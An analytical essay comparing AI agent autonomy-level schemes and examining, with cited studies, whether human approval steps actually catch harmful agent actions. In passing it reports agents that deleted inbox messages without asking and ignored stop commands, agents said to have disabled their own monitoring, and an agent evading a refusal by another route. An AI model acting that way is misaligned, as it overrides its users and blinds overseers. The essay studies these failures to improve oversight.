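Someone assessing the agent's current risk most needs to know what it does in use. Its capabilities matter if a control fails, while the design and the company's rules show which controls should be in place. A "Level 4" label based on the design would still describe the product accurately, but it would incorrectly describe every deletion since the click.

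### What each scheme ranks

Morris and colleagues define six autonomy levels, separate from their performance levels. Level 0 involves no AI. At the higher levels, the AI is a tool (1), a consultant that helps when asked (2), a collaborator on equal terms (3), an expert that leads the work while a person guides it (4), and a fully autonomous agent (5). They write that greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels. For example, they think Autonomy Level 4 will likely work with a general system at performance Level 3, and Autonomy Level 5 with one at performance Level 4 or 5.

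These are predictions about what people could deploy successfully. Morris and colleagues do not recommend giving a system as much autonomy as it can handle. They point out that even when cars can drive themselves anywhere, a learner or a driving examiner may want a car that can't.

Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels rank a design choice, the user's role, from operator (1) through collaborator (2), consultant (3) and approver (4) to observer (5). However, the test they propose for assigning a level measures something closer to the agent's ability. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the pass mark, it is at Level 5. Otherwise, a user gives Level 4 help, such as approvals, then adds Level 3 help, and so on until the agent passes.

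The test measures the least help an agent needs, which may differ from the help it gets. Suppose an agent that corrects postcodes gets 85 per cent right alone and 96 per cent right when someone answers its questions. With a pass mark of 95 per cent, the test might put it at Level 3. The company could still run it all night with nobody there to answer. A manager would be wrong to assume from the "3" that a person was closely involved.

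*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes a way to work out a level without running the agent, by scoring its orchestration code, the software that runs it. This is cheaper and safer than watching the agent act, and should reveal whether the code contains an approval step. Feng and colleagues object that code alone does not show how users and agents interact. The code could not have revealed what the employee would do with the "don't ask again" button.

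Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving automation levels to AI agents. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and their scale runs from A.0 (none) to A.5 (full). Several levels, however, describe the duties of the "principal", the person or system that directs the agent. At A.2, for instance, the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. The scale therefore combines what an agent can do with how someone supervises it.

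*Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil, uses one scale for what a system can do and another for how much autonomy it is allowed. Reviewers first rate the system's capability from C1 to C5. This rating caps its autonomy, so a C3 system can go no higher than A3. Reviewers then use the company's existing risk assessment to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and choose a lower autonomy level if it is not. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system.

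ExxonMobil has applied the two scales to a system that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate the system C4 because it can plan and carry out a repair when given a goal. Each of the smaller agents inside it is only C3, so rating them separately would have underestimated the whole system. The company runs the system at A3, with human approval for consequential actions, because an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it.

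A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is rated C3 for capability but only A2 for allowed autonomy, so it gives advice and people do the rest. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. These cases show how reviewers can restrict a capable system. To find out whether the decisions reduced harm, the company would have to compare mistakes and losses at different levels.

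The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has a shorter scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. It has four degrees of "action autonomy":

- the system recommends and a human decides whether to act
- the system proposes an action and goes ahead only if a human approves
- the system acts unless a human stops it
- the system acts with no human involvement

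These degrees describe who controls an action and resemble several steps on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale for undersea robots. They are not a finished tool for regulators, and the OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* suggests that later work could develop classifications by autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) aims to score a system's behaviour on seven dimensions, including tool use, memory and setting goals, each with levels from 0 to 5. Every system gets two scores on each dimension, one for working on a user's task and one for being idle. To reach Level 4 when idle, a system has to act from its own internal state after testers remove every prompt, schedule and outside event that could have triggered the action. An agent that wakes at midnight because of a timer gets at most Level 2 for doing so.

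On this scale, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code averages 2.29 when working and 0.57 when idle. The 2.29 combines scores from 1 (for memory and for social behaviour) to 4 (for acting on its environment), and Presgraves acknowledges the usual problem with averaging levels. The evidence is also thin, because Presgraves did all the scoring alone and relied mainly on public documents for five of the six systems. The sixth, a companion called Airi, is Presgraves's own product and the only one that passed the idle test.

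### The database agent on every scale

In the comparison below, the database agent works as its vendor designed it and needs approval only for deletions. We also assume that it can plan the work from a general instruction, that the company makes a backup every night, and that nobody has clicked "don't ask again".

| Scheme | What the levels rank | The agent's level | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|
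| Morris and colleagues | How people and AI work together | 4, on a scale from 0 to 5 | The AI leads and a person gives guidance and feedback |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role in the design | 4, from 1 to 5 | The user signs off consequential actions |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Ability to act without direction, and the principal's part | 3, from 0 to 5 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions |
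| Zheng and colleagues, capability | What the system can do | 4, from 1 to 5 | Plans and completes work from a goal |
| Zheng and colleagues, allowed autonomy | What the organisation permits | 3, from 1 to 5 | Acts under supervision, with approval or a way to undo mistakes |
| OECD degrees, in Lassiter and Bent | Who controls an action | Second of four for deletions, third or fourth for merges | Deletions need approval, merges do not |
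| Presgraves | Behaviour when working and when idle | No single level | Perhaps 3 for pursuing goals when working, and 2 for starting on a timer |

The vendor could call this agent Level 4 in its brochure while the company calls it Level 3 in a report to its board, and both could be truthful because they are using different scales. The lower number would not mean that the company had rated the agent more cautiously.

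Some of these placements are debatable. An agent at A.4 in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme can do all tasks alone "in certain circumstances". If that can mean whenever no deletion is involved, the database agent might be at A.4 instead of A.3. Two careful reviewers could place the agent at different levels even if they agreed about everything it does.

Under the OECD degrees, the agent's deletions and merges need separate ratings because the agent handles them differently. The merges are at the third degree if an employee watches them and can stop one, and at the fourth if nobody does. The other schemes give the agent one level based mainly on its approval step, which covers deletions, so the level draws attention to them and away from the merges.

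By contrast, the approval step hardly affects the scores on Presgraves's scale, because none of the tests for the seven dimensions measures whether an agent needs permission to act. If the company removed the approvals, every score might stay the same.

The names of the levels are no easier to compare than the numbers. Morris and colleagues put "Consultant" at Level 2 and "Collaborator" at Level 3, while Feng and colleagues reverse the two. The order differs because Morris and colleagues name the AI's role and Feng and colleagues name the user's. An AI consultant waits for a person to ask it something, but when the user is the consultant, the AI runs the project and asks the person.

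Even experts may be unable to convert one scale into another. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, uses Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.3 as the minimum autonomy for including an agent. It equates A.3 with Level 2 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on the survey. The database agent closely matches the wording of A.3, but it is at Level 4 in the other scheme because its user only approves deletions and does not share the work. The conversion may be adequate for a minimum requirement, but it would place this agent two levels too low.

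### Safety conditions inside the definitions

Most of these levels could apply to a badly behaved agent as easily as to a well-behaved one. A few definitions include something relevant to safety, and a reader could mistake it for a finding about the agent.

Morris and colleagues write that their Level 5 implicitly assumes an AI that can act "in an aligned fashion" without continuous human oversight and consult people when needed. "Aligned" here means roughly that the AI does what people intend. Read strictly, Level 5 excludes an agent that runs without any human control but pursues the wrong goals. That agent would not fit the lower levels either, because they all involve a person.

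The same paper lists misalignment as an example of a risk that Level 5 introduces. That makes sense if developers should achieve alignment before they use Level 5, but not if alignment is part of what "Level 5" means. Morris and colleagues do not include an alignment test in the level. If a vendor describes a product as Level 5, a buyer who has read the paper might assume that someone has shown it to be aligned, when the vendor may only have made it run without a human.

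At the top level of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user has only a log and an off switch. An agent can be at this level without behaving well. They think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for work so complex that human involvement would make it worse, and for closed environments such as simulations.

An emergency switch is a real control, but it only works if someone notices the problem in time. If the database agent starts deleting the wrong records at midnight and no employee reads the log until nine, the deletions can continue for nine hours before anyone uses the switch.

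Level 4 has a less obvious gap, because the user approves "consequential" actions but someone has to decide which actions those are. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may find this difficult to judge. The database agent avoids the problem by following a fixed rule to ask before every deletion. An agent that asked only when it thought a deletion was important would also be at Level 4, but would be much harder to check.

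Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy (A.5) undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned. These conditions are not part of the definition of A.5, so an agent can be at that level without meeting any of them. A buyer can infer from an A.5 rating that the conditions matter, but still has to find out whether they hold.

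They also rate an agent's effect on the world on a separate scale, "efficacy", which runs from E.0 to E.5. The rating depends on both how much the agent can change and the kind of environment it works in. This separates an AI adviser that recommends trades from one that can make trades worth millions of dollars, even if neither needs supervision. The same model can get very different ratings when it has different tools.

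The database agent is hard to place on this scale. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, "mediated" ones in which an agent affects the world only through people, and physical ones in which it handles tangible objects. The database agent edits real customer records without a person in between, but it handles no tangible objects. They describe the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement, and covering live computer systems would be a good first refinement.

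Of all these schemes, Zheng and colleagues' scale of allowed autonomy has the most safety built into it. At A3, each action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the damage. The nightly backup is therefore part of why the database agent is at A3. If the company stopped making backups and had no other protection against wrong merges, the agent would no longer meet the definition, even with the same software.

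Someone still has to check that the actions are reversible. An employee can restore two merged customer records from last night's backup. But if the billing system has already sent one customer the other's bill, restoring the backup won't undo that. Zheng and colleagues warn that reversibility depends heavily on the application. They contrast a coding agent that saves its changes to a version history with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant.

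If a company follows the whole process, an allowed level such as "A3" also means that reviewers assessed the risk and accepted it, which is more than the other levels provide. But the evidence is in the assessment, and another company could give the same agent the same level after a weaker assessment.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of their sessions. Among users who had completed about 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. The users had changed how they supervised the agent, so the same product had a different level of autonomy depending on who was using it.

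The experienced users were still paying attention, and interrupted Claude Code in around 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops. In OECD terms, many experienced users had moved from approving each action to letting the agent act unless they stopped it. The extra interruptions don't prove closer supervision, because experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction.

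The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, which suggests that people's habits and the product were changing as well as the models' abilities. It fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

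Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. As evidence, it cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50 per cent success rate, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. An agent that fails half the time may be useful to a programmer who can test the result, but unfit to work alone on a customer database. Anthropic also cautions that METR's estimate is not directly comparable with its own measure of how much autonomy people give models.

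The agent's own behaviour also affects its autonomy. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", so it can't be determined from the design alone.

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by customers' agents, a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent. About 8,000 actions, or 0.8 per cent, appeared to be irreversible. The 73 per cent is probably too high, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Some customers may review their agents' work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

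Anthropic found that people were less involved in harder work. Humans had some involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent of those on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. That may be because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

These figures date from when Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that from 14 August new sessions on most individual and team plans would use an automated check instead. The check lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic said it would extend this default to most of its Claude apps.

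Many users had already turned the approvals off. Anthropic reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. Anyone who assigned an autonomy level based on the default settings would have overestimated how often people approved the agent's actions. These figures don't measure whether the approvals made the agent safer.

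The new default is also hard to place in Feng and colleagues' scheme. Level 4 does not fit well because the user no longer approves most consequential actions. But the user can still interrupt and redirect the agent, which Level 5 rules out. None of the five levels includes a role for an automated check that is separate from both the agent and its user.

The AI Agent Index covers more products in less depth. Staufer and colleagues described 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They did not test how the agents behaved, so their levels mostly reflect design. Chat agents were at Levels 1 to 3 in the scheme of Feng and colleagues, and agents that operate a web browser were at Levels 4 to 5, according to the AI Agent Index's summary. (The lowest chat level is puzzling, because the survey was supposed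 to include only agents at Level 2 or above.)

The AI Agent Index reports that business agents were at Levels 1 to 2 while customers were setting them up and at Levels 3 to 5 once they were running. A manager who tried out an agent while building it would have been closely involved in every step, and might not expect the finished agent to work almost alone.

A high autonomy level did not usually come with published safety evidence. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 13 of the 30 agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy. Developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those 13. The other nine may have passed unpublished tests, but a buyer could not have known that from the autonomy level.

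A company can measure its own agent's autonomy in use by counting how often people step in. Lassiter and Bent list two such measures, the share of tasks with a human intervention and the number of interventions per step. If staff stepped in on four of the database agent's 200 nightly runs, the first measure would be 2 per cent. That could mean the agent rarely makes mistakes or the staff rarely check its work, so the company would also need to review a sample of the runs without an intervention.

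### Who decides, and where to look for hazards

An autonomy level from a known scheme is good evidence of who is responsible for which decisions. It is therefore a useful starting point for a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Zheng and colleagues describe how the typical source of failure changes as an organisation allows more autonomy. An analyst could use their account to decide where to look for failures in the database agent at each level.

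| Allowed autonomy | Where failures tend to come from | What to examine in the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| A2: gives advice | Bad advice that people follow | Whether staff can compare a recommendation with the customer's history |
| A3: acts under supervision | Unwanted actions | The approval step for deletions, and whether staff can reverse a wrong merge |
| A4: pursues a goal within fixed limits | Mistakes in the goal or the limits | Whether "closed accounts" in its instructions includes accounts suspended over an unpaid bill |
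| A5: acts within a general policy | Gaps in the policy or in accountability | Who authorised the agent, and who answers for its wrong deletions |

Feng and colleagues similarly suggest that developers test the parts of a Level 2 or 3 agent that decide when and how to ask the user for help. At Levels 4 and 5, they suggest testing long-term planning more rigorously, because people are unlikely to correct a bad plan.

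The analysis should list who decides on each kind of action, since someone may still review the database agent's merges even if the agent is labeled "Level 4".

Agents at adjacent levels may also pose similar risks. Feng and colleagues imagine a safety test of whether an agent can earn money by itself, in which a Level 5 agent succeeds and a Level 4 agent fails. If the Level 4 agent failed only because it was waiting for a user to click "approve", the two agents pose similar risks, even though the test result makes the Level 4 agent look safer.

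An autonomy level is especially useful when a company is about to change it. If the database agent moves from Level 4 to Level 5 in Feng and colleagues' scheme, the employee stops approving deletions. The company then needs another control for any hazard it relied on that employee to catch, such as the deletion of a paying customer's record. The risk from wrong merges stays the same because nobody was approving merges.

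## Whether human approval makes a lower autonomy level safe

The more wrong deletions the employee was stopping, the more protection the company loses by removing the approvals. If the employee caught nearly all of them, Level 4 was much safer than Level 5 for this job. If the employee approved everything, the two levels carried almost the same risk, and the approvals only slowed the agent down.

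To conclude from "Level 4" that the agent is safe, a manager has to accept six premises:

1. A human must approve the action.
2. The human sees what matters about it.
3. The human has the time and skill to judge it.
4. The human would refuse a bad action.
5. A refusal stops the action.
6. The agent asks whenever it should.

The level requires only that someone approve, and in Feng and colleagues' scheme the approver may be another AI agent. The other conditions depend on the product and the workplace, and any of them can be false even when the level is correct. All six conditions must also be true of the same action, because an employee who reads every request carefully still can't stop a deletion that the agent never submitted for approval.

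### What the request shows

Suppose the database agent requests the employee's approval to delete record 48213. The employee cannot tell from the number whether the customer has closed the account. If the request also listed the customer's last order and unpaid bills, the employee could spot a wrong deletion much more easily, but the agent would still be at Level 4.

Human approval gives little protection when users turn it off or can't tell from a request what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that work on users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not how it would affect the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks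 routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Because the paper examines only reports of trouble, it doesn't measure how often approval works.

People supervising an agent live can miss what it does. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate a screen, on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they might not want. The display showed the agent's written plan next to its live actions. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

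### Time and skill

If the database agent submits 400 deletions a day for approval and each takes two minutes to check properly, one employee would need more than 13 hours to check them all. That is longer than a working day, so most requests would get a glance at best.

People can also miss errors even when they have time. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people each to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

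Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent use of AI agents did not help. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. This does not prove that more time would have led to more fixes, because fixing a defect itself takes time.

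Reviewing a program is harder than approving one deletion, so the 39 per cent figure may not apply to the database company. But the confidence ratings suggest that asking employees whether they feel sure of their decisions is a poor way for a manager to check the approvals.

Researchers who study how people work with machines have long known of similar problems, such as *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier findings that how much people rely on a machine depends on their trust in it, their workload and its reliability. Approvers can also grow complacent, as some drivers do. An employee who has approved 500 correct deletions has good reason to expect the next one to be correct.

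Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. Tau is 1 if the rankings agree completely, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
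|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance when people take over after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to help people while it worked and to leave them less able to cope when it failed. The workload result fell just short of statistical significance. The averages measure how consistently outcomes changed with automation, but not how large the changes were.

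This is some evidence for keeping autonomy low, but it may not favour Level 4 over Level 5. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that helps choose an action. The average tau in these experiments was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 after a breakdown, although only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. Level 4 and Level 5 agents both choose the action, so an employee who only approves deletions may lose almost as much awareness of the work as one who only reads the log.

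Most of the participants were students, and taking over from a broken machine is a different task from refusing a bad request. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss the meta-analysis in a debate about levels of automation. They doubt that such experiments can predict performance at all in complex systems, which they consider "essentially unpredictable". If they are right, the database company will learn more by testing its own approvals than by looking up an autonomy level.

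### How often people refuse

Feng and colleagues leave open how developers can keep an approver engaged enough to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", or approving requests without really considering them. The available figures suggest that rubber stamping is common.

Users of Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. An approval rate cannot by itself show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent were safe. To find out what reviewers miss, someone has to plant a request that they should refuse.

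Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, it replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers had none of their own files or money at risk, so people at work might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing these approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, reviewers would have to catch almost four times as many of these commands as the testers did to stop even half of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or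 a need to keep moving rather than growing trust in the agent.

Rubber-stamping can make two autonomy levels almost equally risky. Feng and colleagues give the example of a Level 4 agent that needs only one easily obtained approval to earn money. If the user approves 97 per cent of such requests, the agent is blocked on only three of every 100 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also worry that an agent whose goals conflict with its user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier and riskier actions. Even a user who was careful at first might not notice the change, because each request would be only slightly riskier than the last.

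### What happens after a refusal

One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on with another approach. The person could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the limit behind the refusals. Users often want an agent to try another approach, for example when it can finish a job without opening a confidential file. It is a problem if the user objected to the result and the agent treats the refusal as an objection to the method.

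The database agent could make this mistake without breaking any rule. If an employee refuses to let it delete a customer's record as a duplicate, the agent could still merge that record into another one, because merges need no approval. The customer's record would disappear anyway. To prevent this, the company would have to apply the refusal to every action that would remove the record.

A refusal may also come too late or have no effect. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking, and did not stop when she told it to. Yan points out that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced limit. A safer design would have separate software block each deletion until the user clicks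 "approve", whether or not the agent asks.

### Whether the agent asks

Many agents have no fixed rule like the database agent's, so they have to judge which actions need approval, and they can be wrong about what the user has already allowed. Anthropic gives examples adapted from its internal log of incidents. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code, the agent issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI has described agents that took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

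An agent may also ask for approval of the final step but not of the choices that lead to it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but it sometimes chose among several valid options without consulting the user. The user might then approve an order without knowing a cheaper option existed.

A separate automated check can help, but it also has to determine what the user has allowed. Anthropic tested its own check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

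### Where approval reduces harm

Approval works better when there are few requests and each one is easy to understand. Yan measured this with 113 people with no professional software background, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and payments. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Each request described the action in plain words, including any recipient or amount of money.

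The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the actions that went too far and allowed 94.1 per cent of the necessary ones. On average, they stopped about four of the seven unwanted actions, all of which would have gone ahead without approvals or other checks, and blocked fewer than one of the 11 necessary actions. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Of these 34 participants, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Only 21 per cent let it post publicly that they were travelling. The 59.6 per cent may therefore understate how well people refuse actions they object to. But the day was short and nothing real was at stake, so the study cannot show how people would behave after months of requests.

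Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that the assistant asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unwanted actions than those who decided on every action. Participants nevertheless reported a high sense of control with each design.

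Claude Code users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic reports that they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Many may reject a plan because they want something different rather than because it is dangerous, but they still have to consider the plan to know that.

Frequent checks do not always slow the work down either. In an experiment with 48 participants, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps reduced task completion time by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Early checks could also prevent harm if they catch a mistake before the agent builds on it, but this experiment measured time rather than harm.

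People can also stop an agent without knowing exactly what is wrong. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, supervision improved the results because participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the full terms and conditions. Supervising the agent made them less aware of the manipulative designs, but their caution still protected them from some.

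A missed error usually does less harm if the action can be undone. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission systems should consider reversibility, instead of treating all actions of one type as equally risky. About 0.8 per cent of the actions in Anthropic's earlier sample were irreversible. An agent that asked for approval only for those would make about one request for every 125 actions, and a reviewer might have time to read each request properly. The software would still have to recognise which actions are irreversible, and a company might also want approval for some costly reversible ones.

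Anthropic accepts that a careful person can do better than its automated check. It calls the change "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A buyer cannot tell from an autonomy level whether the person approving actions will be that careful or will be worn down by hundreds of requests a day.

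### Combining the rates

Harmful actions get through when the agent fails to ask and when a person wrongly approves them, and these failures add up. Suppose the database vendor drops the fixed rule and lets the agent ask only about deletions it considers risky. If the agent asks about 90 per cent of the harmful ones (an invented figure) and the employee catches 60 per cent of those (close to the rate in Yan's study), 46 per cent of the harmful deletions still go through.

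share stopped = 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54

The other 46 per cent of harmful deletions go ahead, because the agent never asks about 10 per cent and the employee approves another 36 per cent. If one refusal in ten also fails to stop the agent, the share that is stopped falls to about 49 per cent.

Stopping 54 per cent of wrong deletions could be well worth an employee's time, but it may not be enough to support the company's intended claim. If the agent alone would wrongly delete 10 in every 10,000 records, approvals would reduce that to 4.6, still above the limit of one. To meet the limit, approvals would have to stop at least 90 per cent of the wrong deletions. The agent asks about only 90 per cent of them, so the employee would have to catch every wrong deletion submitted for approval.

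The vendor could make the agent ask more often, but the employee might then read each request less carefully. The results from Anthropic's testers show how this could let more harmful deletions through. If the agent asked about 90 per cent of harmful deletions and little else, and the employee caught 17 per cent of those, the employee would stop about 15 per cent of all harmful deletions. If the agent asked about everything and the employee's catch rate fell to 5 per cent, the employee would stop only 5 per cent.

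The company can measure both rates. It can use a copy of the database to set up cases likely to lead the agent into wrong deletions, and count how often the agent asks first. It can also plant 100 wrong requests among the employee's real ones, with safeguards so that approving them has no effect. If the employee catches 60, the true catch rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The company should plant some of the requests late in a shift, when the employee has approved hundreds of others.

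## How AI levels are used, and whether readers take them for approval

Planting wrong requests takes preparation and staff time, so many companies will want an easier way to decide how closely to check an agent. Three documents from 2026 use autonomy levels to help decide who must sign off on an AI system, which controls it needs, or who may use it. If a company skipped checks on a system only because its level was low, the company would be treating the level as evidence that the risk was acceptable.

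### Levels that set the amount of checking

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body for computer security, asked its members whether it should develop autonomy levels for AI agents. *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, by CSA chief executive Reavis (2026), sketches six levels that deliberately resemble SAE International's. At Level 0, the AI only gives information. A human approves every action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3, the AI acts alone within set boundaries, such as approving expenses of up to $1,000. At Level 4, people only watch for problems. At Level 5, the AI sets its own goals, which Reavis considers unsuitable for companies today.

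Reavis writes that "autonomy alone doesn't determine risk". A Level 3 agent whose actions are easy to reverse poses a different risk from a Level 3 agent that moves money. Reavis suggests a matrix that combines autonomy with capability, so an agent that can make payments would have extra controls at every autonomy level. Software would have to enforce the limits, because a written policy cannot stop an agent with access to the live system.

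But the sketch also allows less checking at lower levels. A Level 1 system might need only the business owner's approval and a yearly review, while a Level 4 system might need an executive's approval and a weekly review. The database agent's deletions fit the CSA's Level 1, because an employee approves each one. If the company classified the whole agent by that step, it could deploy the agent with only the business owner's approval and review it once a year. That would be reasonable if employees' approvals reliably stopped harmful deletions, but Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands.

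Reavis also calls the risk at Level 0 "minimal" because the AI cannot act. But an AI that only advises, such as ExxonMobil's system for oil wells, can still cause harm when people follow its advice.

Reavis is also too confident about the driving levels. Reavis writes that consumers understand them, but researchers found no name that made Levels 2 to 4 clear to people. Reavis also says that a Level 2 vehicle needs less rigorous validation than a Level 4 vehicle. That may be true of the software, but Koopman would require the maker of a Level 2 car to show that it keeps drivers attentive, which is also difficult. Reavis presents the levels as an invitation to discussion and does not settle how anyone would audit them.

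### A tier set by the worst score

A low level carries less weight in Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). They adopt the five levels of Feng and colleagues, and cite the driving levels to show that such scales can "anchor regulation and industry practice". The assessor picks an agent's level, then scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on 12 dimensions, including what it has authority to do, how many people a mistake could affect, whether anyone can reverse its actions, and how sensitive its data is.

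| Risk tier | Which agents get it | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Low | Those that score 1 on every dimension | Documentation, basic human oversight, logs |
| 2: Medium | Those whose highest score is 2 | Limits on behaviour, an off switch, closer monitoring |
| 3: High | Those with a 3 on any dimension, and all Level 5 agents | Validation by an outside party, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

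Level 5 is enough to put an agent in the high tier, but Level 1 is not enough to put it in the low tier. In one of the examples, a system that only advises people is at Level 1 or 2 and scores mostly 1s, but it is still in the high tier because it handles regulated data.

The published rule also includes an average of the 12 scores, with a cut-off of 1.5 between low and medium. Averaging ordinal scores makes little sense, but here the average can never change the tier, because an agent with a 1 on every dimension averages exactly 1, and an agent that averages 1.5 or more must have at least one score of 2 or 3.

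A more serious weakness is that the scores depend on judgement. Under the rubric, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3 for authority. But Liu and colleagues give their example agent, which makes purchases and payments, a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. That score puts the agent in the medium tier, whereas a 3 would have put it in the high tier. They call their example scores illustrative and acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently.

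The database agent's Level 4 corresponds to medium risk. If the customers' records count as regulated data, the agent is high risk, and the company should have an outside party validate it. That tier would be a reason to run the 30,000 trial deletions but could not replace them, because none of the 12 dimensions measures how often the agent makes mistakes. A "low risk" rating in this scheme is a prediction based on the kind of work an agent does.

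### Tiers of access

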